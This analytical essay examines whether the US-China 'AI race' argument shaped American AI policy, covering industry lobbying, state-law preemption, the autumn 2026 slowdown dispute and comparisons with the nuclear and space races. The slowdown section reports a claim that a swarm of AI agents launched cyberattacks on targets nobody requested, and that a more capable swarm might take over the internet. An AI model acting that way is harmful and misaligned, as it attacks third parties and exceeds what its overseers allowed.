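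The evidence that China's goals are different is fairly good for what its government says and funds in public, but weaker for what its leaders want. Kulacki relies largely on one unnamed Chinese expert, who told a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China were interested in AGI but that it wasn't driving Communist Party policy. An expert speaking to foreigners has reasons to make China sound unthreatening. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that China's leaders deliberate in private, so scholars must infer their intentions from public messages and rule changes.

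Some evidence suggests that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's announcement of a one-trillion-yuan investment and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also openly aim for AGI. But Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they saw less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and no obvious Chinese attempt to reach superintelligence first.

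How much should the lack of visible signs reassure anyone? Suppose an American official starts out thinking it equally likely that China is or isn't racing to AGI, and that a secret project would have a 50% chance of staying hidden. If no project comes to light, the chance that China is racing falls to one third:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3

That leaves a 2/3 chance that China is being cautious, which is the break-even point in the two-country game. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how two reasonable officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

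US policy doesn't fully fit the race story. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the winner would take everything would be unlikely to supply its rival. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (worldspiritsockpuppet) makes the related point that many people may be building AI very fast even though speed isn't their best strategy.

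On balance, the two governments are competing for AI leadership, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is racing to AGI. This weakens the claim that America must get to AGI first or lose to China. The security dilemma remains, because the two countries can frighten each other without having the same goal. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, explain that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An American general may therefore see a threat in AI that China built for its factories.

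### Which steps researchers have tested

Talk of a race can cause one only if it changes what people in power believe. Researchers have tested its effect only on ordinary Americans, and in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment, the nationalist text did not visibly raise support for military AI. Nobody appears to have measured whether such talk changes officials' estimates of what China will do or of what winning is worth.

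For talk of a race to cause one, American talk must also affect decisions in Beijing. The evidence is mostly about the effects of actions rather than talk. After the United States restricted chip exports, China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which each side's measures provoke the other. But China would have had reason to respond to the loss of chips even if no American had mentioned a race. To isolate the effect of words, researchers could show Chinese policy advisers an American statement on AI, include race language for a random half of them, and ask them all how likely the United States would be to respect a shared limit.

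There is more direct evidence that competition reduces safety once people believe they are in a race. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, fear of falling behind was one reason players made unsafe choices. Governments may act differently, because they have to deal with advisers, laws and voters, while the players were playing for themselves. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* follow from its assumptions and have not been checked against the behaviour of real AI developers.

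A simulation called Intelligence Rising comes closer to showing the whole sequence from talk of a race to an actual one. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The session shows how quickly well-informed people can choose escalation. But the moderator decided that an invasion had become more likely, so that result isn't evidence of how Beijing would react.

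## How the race argument entered American policy

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race.

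China's AI plan gave American officials a real reason for concern, because an authoritarian government aimed to lead in a powerful technology by 2030. The further idea that whoever comes second loses for good came mostly from Americans, and it became influential in Washington only several years later.

Technology companies soon began citing Chinese competition in arguments about domestic rules. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg at a hearing on privacy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg told them that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

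The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it, gave the argument official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. It warned that China's progress should worry all Americans. It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

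In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Developers need thousands of these chips to train a leading model, so the controls were an attempt to slow China down. The Commerce Department justified them by citing military uses, including weapons development. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

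OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and some officials began to worry about AGI. Transformer describes three ideas that spread among them: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas turn an ordinary technological rivalry into a race with a finish line. In January 2025, the news site Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

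### One argument, opposite policies

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". But Sacks was using the race argument to defend a decision that Trump had made before anyone in Washington could have absorbed the news about R1. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its 2024 platform, objecting that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, without mentioning China.

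Two months later OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for a national AI plan. The company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, by Transformer's count. OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. Looser copyright limits would save OpenAI money regardless of competition with China, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

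The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. It opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up construction, discourage state AI rules and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. But it also promised to test leading models for national security risks and enforce chip export controls more strictly.

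Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it is a rare example of American race language, rather than a trade measure, affecting a debate in China.

Officials in both administrations said they wanted to win, but they meant different things by it.

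| | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| What winning means | Reaching AGI before China | Having the world run on American technology |
| Chips | Keep the best ones from China | Sell more widely, with some limits |
| Rules at home | Safety reporting by developers | As few as possible |
| Allies in industry and research | Anthropic, Eric Schmidt's circle, the research groups CSET and RAND | Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz |

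David Sacks has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI systems run on American chips than if China learns to make its own. That makes sense if AGI is far off and the contest is over market share. If AGI is only a few years away, selling chips to China helps a rival build it first. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. The disagreement about chips therefore depends largely on how soon each side expects AGI. Both sides can describe their policy as the way to beat China, so the race argument can't by itself explain either one.

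### Whether companies sold the idea

Transformer argues that companies and their investors spread the race story because it served them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". Scale AI won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks describes it as an open secret in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

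People also moved between these organisations and the government. Jason Matheny worked at the commission and at CSET. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had overlapped with him, became White House technology advisers under Biden. Among Trump's officials, David Sacks had invested in AI companies, Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios came from Scale AI.

This is good evidence that people with a stake in the policy repeated the argument and had access to policymakers, but weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone. A president who already wants to compete with China will hire advisers who agree, and those advisers are likely to come from places where people think about AI and China. At least one of Altman's listeners concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch".

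The chip controls are hard to explain as the result of industry lobbying, because they cost American chip companies sales in one of their largest markets. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stronger ones. Anthropic supported the controls, but in October 2022 it was a young company with no product on sale. Officials who expected China's army to use the chips had their own reason to act, which Sullivan stated publicly.

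Transformer's account is stronger on domestic rules, where the companies that made the argument stood to gain directly and officials had less independent reason to think that, say, a California testing law threatened national security. The article is also more credible because it criticises organisations close to its own backers. Its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for work at CSET and RAND.

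Some of the people promoting the race argument evidently believed it. Werner thinks companies and investors that benefit from geopolitical conflict are mostly motivated by profit, but finds in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deep conviction that the winner in AI takes everything. Belief can be distinguished from self-interest only when the two would lead someone to support different policies, which is why the events of autumn 2026 are unusually informative.

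### State AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to pass preemption in the Senate and argued that a patchwork of state rules would hold America back against China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads about the race that year. Its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

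Opponents, many of them Republicans, answered that Congress wanted to cancel state protections without replacing them with federal ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices, said states should be free to protect their citizens until Congress acted on children's online safety and privacy. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to remove the ban after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Still, the race argument had not united even Republican senators, who belonged to the president's own party.

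Trump then pursued much the same goal without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that says the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and calls state regulation an obstacle to winning it. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so the order's effect depends on judges and on whether states give in. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-September 2026.

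The race argument therefore failed in the Senate and succeeded in the White House within six months. The two decisions differed in who had the power to make them and how many others those people had to persuade. Neither China nor public opinion had changed much in that time.

### Testing before release

The first big fight over pre-release review was in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, answered that the largest developers would only have to run tests they had already promised to run.

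Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His main stated reason was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, so the veto isn't clear evidence that the China argument succeeded. He may have had other motives, such as pleasing an important industry in his state. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

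Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government, until Trump revoked it. By May 2026 Trump was reportedly considering government oversight of new models. The Miami Herald's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say* contrasts this with his early light touch, adopted in a race to beat China. The order he signed in June let companies decide whether the government should review their models.

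In the same month, however, the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for about two weeks because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Garekar explains that they had to use export-control law because the country has no safety law written for AI. The ban suggests that staying ahead of China did not outweigh everything else for the administration, which accepted a delay to address a specific, immediate danger even though it would not accept a rule that might cause delays in future.

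A voluntary review also leaves officials with a cruder choice between banning a worrying model once it is already on sale and doing nothing. Regular testing before release might have found the same weakness earlier and taken less time, so the lighter rule wasn't obviously faster.

### The slowdown dispute of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and he feared this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that summer on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire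 internet.

In the essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want to halt training, and presents the plan as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. He would keep the chip controls so that China couldn't use that time to catch up.

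Amodei continued to accept the race argument. In 2024 he had proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping chips from their rivals, and he still thought it dangerous for an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first. But he now argued that the lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support.

Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, replied the next day. Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Johnson also rejected a moratorium, which Amodei had not asked for, and said he wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

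Trump claimed that a slowdown would help China and, separately, that the dangers were exaggerated. He pressed the second claim harder on 14 September, when he called the warnings "a hoax" during a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, at a conference. That claim, if true, would remove any reason to slow down, even without a Chinese rival. But if the dangers are real, someone has to weigh them against the harm of a smaller lead, and neither Trump nor Johnson did so in these remarks.

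David Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, and pointed out that they could face lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Amodei had already argued in his essay that one company acting alone would not be enough, because a careful company would lose ground to careless ones. The administration makes the same argument about countries, but Sacks rejected it for companies.

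Critics attacked the proposal from the other side too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard finds it unclear which capabilities the lead refers to, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would matter so little. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

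These events count against the view that the race argument is mainly a tool AI companies use to avoid regulation, because several of their leaders asked for limits and the politicians used the argument against them. By then, the argument seems to have had supporters in government who no longer needed the companies to make it. Commercial interest could still partly explain the positions companies took. Huang, whose company sells chips to everyone in the race, sided with Trump, and leading companies may gain from rules that keep competitors out, as Sacks said.

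### From the Xi visit to the November proposals

Less than two weeks after dismissing the calls for a slowdown, Trump reached a limited agreement with China. President Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Chinese announcement in Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

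On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of leading technology companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as the government's endorsement of self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that nobody can enforce it, though it leaves room for future laws. Amodei signed but said it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. A few days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that he was still resisting closer cooperation with Beijing.

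Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sounded more willing than President Trump to cooperate with China. On 10 November he said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, while still competing for supremacy (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The American government did not require its own companies to do such testing. Earlier in the year, Bessent had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

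A new American chip rule took effect on 19 November, the second day of a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were due to meet again. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. The rule closes much of this gap in the 2022 controls. It also fits Amodei's plan better than Trump's rhetoric does, because the United States has more room to slow down if China has less computing power. But a Chinese official could just as easily read the rule as proof that talk of cooperation is a cover for containing China.

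On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He repeats that stopping altogether is neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

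Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed people. The limits would rise over time, with adequate safeguards required before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they consider AI from commercial, national and human points of view, so national rivalry is one of several considerations. They still call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

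Both proposals need a way to measure progress. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The objection matters for China as well as for American companies, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would trust a limit that the other could evade by gaming the measure.

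Anthropic's own delay looks small compared with the argument about it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay adds little safety but also barely reduces the United States' lead. As of early December, neither Congress nor the president had required any company to slow down.

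### Counting race language

Quotations from speeches show that officials use race language, but it takes a count to show whether they use it more than before. *Mainframes* (2020), by Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues at CSET, provides a count for press coverage, based on more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

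The number of articles about competition can rise while their share of AI coverage falls, if AI coverage as a whole grows faster. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles on AI one year, 100 of them about competition, and 4,000 a few years later, 200 of them about competition. The number about competition has doubled, but their share has fallen from 10% to 5%. Someone who reads only about China will notice the doubling, while an ordinary reader will notice the wider coverage of other topics. The study ended before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the years when the argument had most influence on policy.

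Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's 2025 submission, which is useful but hard to interpret without a comparison. A company would naturally mention China to an administration that talks about it constantly, so the count may reflect the administration's concerns as much as OpenAI's. Comparing OpenAI's submissions to the Biden and Trump administrations, or its submissions in Washington and Brussels, would show how far the company adapts its case to its audience.

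A count of speeches and hearings would also have to separate people who use the framing from people who criticise it. Transformer's article uses the words "race" and "China" often, so a word search would group it with the speeches it criticises. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", so a search for "AI race" in official documents could show a sudden fall even if officials use the race framing as often as before.

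Even a perfect count would measure only how often people use race language, not how much it influences policy, since officials may use it to prepare the public for something they have already decided.

### Policy and public opinion

American policy has favoured speed more than the public does. Nearly two thirds of 1,330 adults in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Miami Herald. The Associated Press reports that most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in autumn 2026. Voters in a Fox News poll were slightly more likely to want state governments than Congress to oversee AI, at about the time Trump signed his order against state rules.

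Several other causes could have produced the same gap even if the race argument had no effect, so the gap alone doesn't show that politicians overruled voters because they heard that China would win.

Trump often goes against public opinion on issues that nobody describes as a race. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) compares his position on AI with his tariffs and the war in Iran. Only a third of adults approved of his handling of tariffs, and 56% opposed the war. A White House spokesperson answered that his instincts had served the country well. A president who relies on instinct on these issues could do the same on AI without a theory about China. On data centers, he has mostly argued that communities that refuse them will end up "backwards and poor", rather than that the country is in a race.

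Political spending is another possible explanation. Technology companies and investors have put large sums into political groups, including more than $100 million for Leading the Future, which Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025. The group supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. A legislator who votes against regulation might be convinced by the argument about China or might fear the group's spending. Donations to Trump's inauguration are weaker evidence, because companies often give to whoever has just won and the amounts were a small share of the total. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, together 2.5% of the $239 million he raised.

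Politicians also lose few votes by ignoring the majority on AI. In the September survey that Gold reported, voters ranked it last among 13 issues, and in August 48% told Reuters/Ipsos that the cost of living would matter most to their vote. Suppose 3% of voters choose a candidate by AI policy, and that 70% of them want stricter rules while 30% want looser ones. Taking the popular side then improves a candidate's margin by

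0.03 × (70 − 30) = 1.2 percentage points

which a well-funded opponent could easily cancel. Voters who do care may not know whom to reward. Few Americans think either party is better on AI, and in the Annenberg survey 22% of both Democrats and Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Trump.

Finally, officials may favour speed because of what they know or believe about China. They receive intelligence that the public doesn't, and people responsible for defence tend to prepare for the worst case. If so, the race argument would describe their reasons accurately without having caused them.

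These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If lobbying matters most, support for light rules should follow donations and committee seats, even among legislators who never mention China. If officials' own beliefs matter most, they should accept measures that hurt American companies, as they did with the chip controls. If the argument persuades people, legislators should change their positions after hearing it, whoever funds them. Researchers could test the last prediction by randomly assigning congressional staff to briefings with or without the China argument, then asking them all about the same bill.

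Security concerns explain the chip controls fairly well, but on state laws and pre-release review, the race argument was probably more useful as a justification that people with different motives could share. A libertarian who dislikes regulation, an investor in AI and a general worried about Taiwan can all say that America must beat China without agreeing on anything else.

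## Comparisons with the nuclear and space races

Long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, American officials warned that a rival might win a technological race. Fear of coming second helped drive the atomic bomb project of the 1940s, the missile build-up around 1960 and the race to the Moon. Governments have since opened many files on these contests, so historians can compare the warnings with what the rival was doing.

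### The German bomb

The Americans and the British initially set out to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one. Several of the scientists who raised the alarm, including Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, were Jewish refugees from Europe, and the danger they described was plausible. According to HistoryNet, German physicists had begun research on uranium two years before the Americans. After an Allied raid damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which the Germans needed for a reactor, they quickly rebuilt it.

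The alarm peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, head of the bomb project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before any American bomb would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence on German work, as Wellerstein points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). He assumed German scientists were as clever as American ones and had reached the same conclusions. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also served his aim of speeding up the American project. That summer the project moved from research to production.

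Compton was right that the Germans understood the physics, but the Americans overestimated their program. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and wrongly concluded that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either.

British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German bomb project was making no progress. Its agents could easily account for the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final while there were still definite possibilities that it was wrong.

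That standard is very hard to meet. Suppose an official starts out thinking that a German bomb project is as likely as not, and that each intelligence report has a 50% chance of missing a real project. Each independent report that finds nothing then halves the odds that the project exists. After four such reports, the odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:16, a probability of about 6%. More of them would lower the probability further but never to zero, so an official who insists on having no doubt at all will keep racing however good the spies are.

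Other American leaders grew less worried during 1944. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the country was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed Allied troops to find German nuclear research, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Years later he called them "irrefutable documentary evidence", a remark that appears in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Wellerstein shows that Goudsmit was less certain in 1944 than this remark suggests and wanted confirmation, while Groves remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

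The Americans began the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler, but carried on with it to make a weapon for use against Japan, which had no atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that planning for use against Japan would shift the project's emphasis. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear there was no race with Germany. Pollsters could not ask Americans whether the work should continue, because the government kept the project secret.

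### The missile gap

In the summer of 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American intelligence agencies spent the next four years trying to predict how many the Soviets would build. The table uses figures from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

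| Source of the figure | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint intelligence estimate, December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | Up to 500 missiles |
| Joint intelligence estimate, February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 launchers |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
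| Later count | End of 1960 | 2 missiles |

According to the CIA's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), the agencies switched from estimating Soviet missiles to estimating launchers in late 1959 because launchers mattered more militarily. Their February 1960 forecast of 140 to 200 launchers was 5.6 to 20 times the September 1961 figure of 10 to 25, which they later lowered again. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union, and never had fewer in the field.

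Analysts had watched successful Soviet missile tests and assumed that mass production would follow. But in about 1958, Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better one. American spy planes could photograph only part of the country, and the analysts concluded that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that as long as any territory remained unseen, Air Force analysts insisted it could hold large numbers of missiles.

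The earlier scare over a "bomber gap" added to the mistake. In the mid-1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range bombers than the United States. When it cut back its bomber programme instead, analysts took this as evidence that it was putting the effort into missiles.

People were also confused about what the forecasts meant. Until January 1960, the Defense Department gave Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union *could* build, which critics then compared with what the United States *planned* to build. That comparison makes almost any rival look dangerous. Comparing the most that China could do in AI with the published plans of American companies would be the same error.

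The Soviet threat was real but greatest in Europe. In the month the agencies cut their ICBM estimate, they also confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them able to hit America's allies in Europe.

### Who gained from the gap

The Air Force's estimates were often higher than the CIA's, while the Army's were often lower. High estimates strengthened the Air Force's case for more American missiles and let Democrats accuse a Republican president of neglecting the country's defence. Even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained from the exaggeration. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power.

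After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Gallup found that half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles, American Heritage reports. In 1960 the figure was 47%, according to Burkee (2004) in USA Today. Both figures are higher than the 36% who told Pew in 2026 that China was ahead in AI, though the AI question may have made it easier to answer "not sure".

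John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in at least nine speeches during the 1960 presidential campaign, according to *Where the Missile Gap Went*. The article adds that two Republican defence secretaries also believed in the gap, so it was not only a partisan invention. Kennedy had also received intelligence estimates that were too high. But the Arms Control Association says he chose the Air Force's figures over the lower ones that officials gave him.

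Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap but could not have given the public an accurate count, because US intelligence agencies did not correct their estimates until 1961, according to the CIA's own history. The National Park Service therefore goes too far when it says that spy photographs had already proved the Soviet weakness. It also says that Eisenhower's administration could not disclose this weakness without revealing how it knew.

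Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, credits Kennedy's victory largely to his use of fears about a missile gap. This is impossible to check, because Kennedy won so narrowly that almost anything could have made the difference. The effect on spending is easier to see. Within months of taking office, Kennedy obtained two increases to the defence budget totalling more than 15%, even though officials had begun to doubt the gap within weeks of his inauguration. Time (1963) later reported that his administration had admitted the gap never existed.

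Talk of a missile gap may also have reduced the United States' prestige somewhat. In the same article, Time argued that Democrats' repeated claims of a Soviet lead in missiles were part of the reason many people abroad had told pollsters that the Soviet Union was stronger. Something similar could be happening with AI, since people in most of the countries Public First polled put China ahead.

### Sputnik and the Moon

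The public had better grounds for alarm over Sputnik, because the Soviet Union had reached space first. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could presumably also carry a warhead to Washington. President Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", while Life magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky". Eisenhower was calmer partly because he knew more. According to *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), intelligence officials had been briefing him on Soviet missiles and space plans for years, whereas most Americans did not know how many projects their own country had under way.

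In 1961, when Gallup first asked who was ahead in space, 38% named the United States, 38% named the Soviet Union and 24% were unsure. That year Kennedy committed the United States to landing a person on the Moon. Polls from the 1960s show less public enthusiasm for the Apollo programme that followed than many people now remember. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that July 1969, when two astronauts walked on the Moon, was the only time in the decade when most Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost, and even then only 53% did. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% said the government was spending too much on space.

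Most polls that asked about government spending on trips to the Moon found a majority opposed, and support rose above half only once, in October 1965. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted to cut the space budget and 16% wanted to raise it. By the end of 1968, according to Scientific American's *Apollo 8*, the shares who wanted the government to "do more" and "do less" in space were about equal, at around 30% each, for the only time in the late 1960s.

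Launius concludes that the government undertook Apollo for political reasons, not because the public demanded it, and that the Cold War crisis behind its early support soon faded. The race argument could therefore sustain a huge programme for most of a decade without majority support. The public mostly went along with the programme, and few people seem to have cared enough to stop it.

In a 1967 Harris poll, 60% of Americans said they would oppose continuing the space programme at its current pace if the Russians were not in space, according to a HuffPost review of old polls. In the same year, 46% opposed the Moon landing and 43% supported it. The 14-point difference in opposition suggests that some of the support depended on the Soviet presence in space, although one question was about the pace of the programme and the other was about the Moon landing.

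Yet most Americans did not consider it particularly important to be the *first* to land someone on the Moon. These answers are consistent if people wanted to avoid leaving space to the Soviet Union but did not care much about reaching the Moon first. Gallup's 2025 survey on AI weapons shows a similar attitude, since more Americans supported developing them if other countries had done so first.

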